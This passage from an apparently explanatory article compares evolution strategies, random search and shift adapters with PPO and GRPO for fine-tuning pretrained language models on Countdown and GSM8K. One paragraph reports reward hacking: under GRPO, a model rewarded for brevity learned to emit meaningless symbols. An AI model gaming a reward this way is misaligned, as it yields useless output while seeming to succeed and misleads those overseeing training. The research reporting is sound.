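3. The program subtracts the mean of the 30 rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It multiplies each copy's noise by the resulting number, averages the 30 results, and adds a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

If the mean reward is 50% and the standard deviation is 2 points, a copy that scores 54% gets a weight of +2 and one that scores 48% gets −1. The model therefore moves towards the noise in the first copy and away from the noise in the second.

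Thirty copies was surprisingly few, since earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Thirty was probably enough because pretrained models have a low effective dimension, which removes most of the difficulty that so many weights would otherwise cause for score-only methods.

Qiu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with PPO, another common form of reinforcement learning, on Countdown. All methods evaluated the same total number of training questions. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models, with GRPO using a group size of 30.

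| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, with an average gain of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each one.

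The smallest model is the most relevant to rare behaviour. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of GRPO's groups of 30 attempts would contain a success, so nearly all of them would provide no training signal. Evolution strategies also need some successes to rank the copies, but they compare scores over many questions, and a change to the weights can raise the success rate on all of them at once. However, an accuracy of 14.4% is still low.

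In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, without checking whether they were correct. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to write a few meaningless symbols, unless an extra penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. With evolution strategies, it never did this in the reported runs, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because evolution strategies favour weights whose neighbours also score well, and weights that exploit the reward usually have neighbours that score badly. This would help protect against faulty checkers, but the comparison covers only one model, one simple reward and four runs per setting.

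Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAM*, question how far the Countdown results generalise. They object that Qiu and colleagues departed from usual practice by training on only 200 examples, using all of them in every round, and keeping 2,000 for testing. On GSM8K, with the standard data split and small batches, ordinary evolution strategies averaged 75.97%, behind PPO at 77.72% and GRPO at 78.34%.

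Sun and colleagues blame the method's tendency to settle on *sharp* solutions, where small changes to the weights quickly reduce the score. Their version first takes a small step in the direction that lowers the reward, draws a second set of copies there, and uses those to decide how to move the original weights. It averaged 78.27%, about the same as GRPO, and used about a tenth of GRPO's graphics memory because it needs no backpropagation.

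The large lead on Countdown therefore doesn't extend to every task, but 30 noisy copies per round can still train a pretrained model about as well as reinforcement learning.

### What pretraining contributes

None of these methods finds a language model without starting from a pretrained one. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion parameters, and only slightly improved a model with 0.5 billion. Large gains began at about 1.5 billion parameters.

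Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They tried 1,000 random changes to its weights and tested each on a straight line. Random search worked best after pretraining on many kinds of curve, when different changes made the network continue the line in different ways, some of them close to the right one. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, its predictions were already almost perfect, and random changes couldn't improve them.

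Gröger and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training to find when these abilities appear. After 9 billion tokens, a shift adapter could already raise accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On most of the harder kinds of question, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been trained on about 105 billion tokens. Once an ability had formed, the same simple adjustment could bring it out at every later stage.

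The adjustment can be very small. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, shift adapters raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a standard method that trains a limited set of extra weights, reached 74.5%. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Most of what these tasks require must therefore already be in the pretrained model.

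But pretraining can't have supplied an arbitrary rule. For example, if a cipher replaces each of the 26 letters according to a random rearrangement of the alphabet, there are about 4 × 10^26 possible ciphers, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. A pretrained model may know how to apply a cipher, but the training examples or the checker still have to provide those 88 bits.
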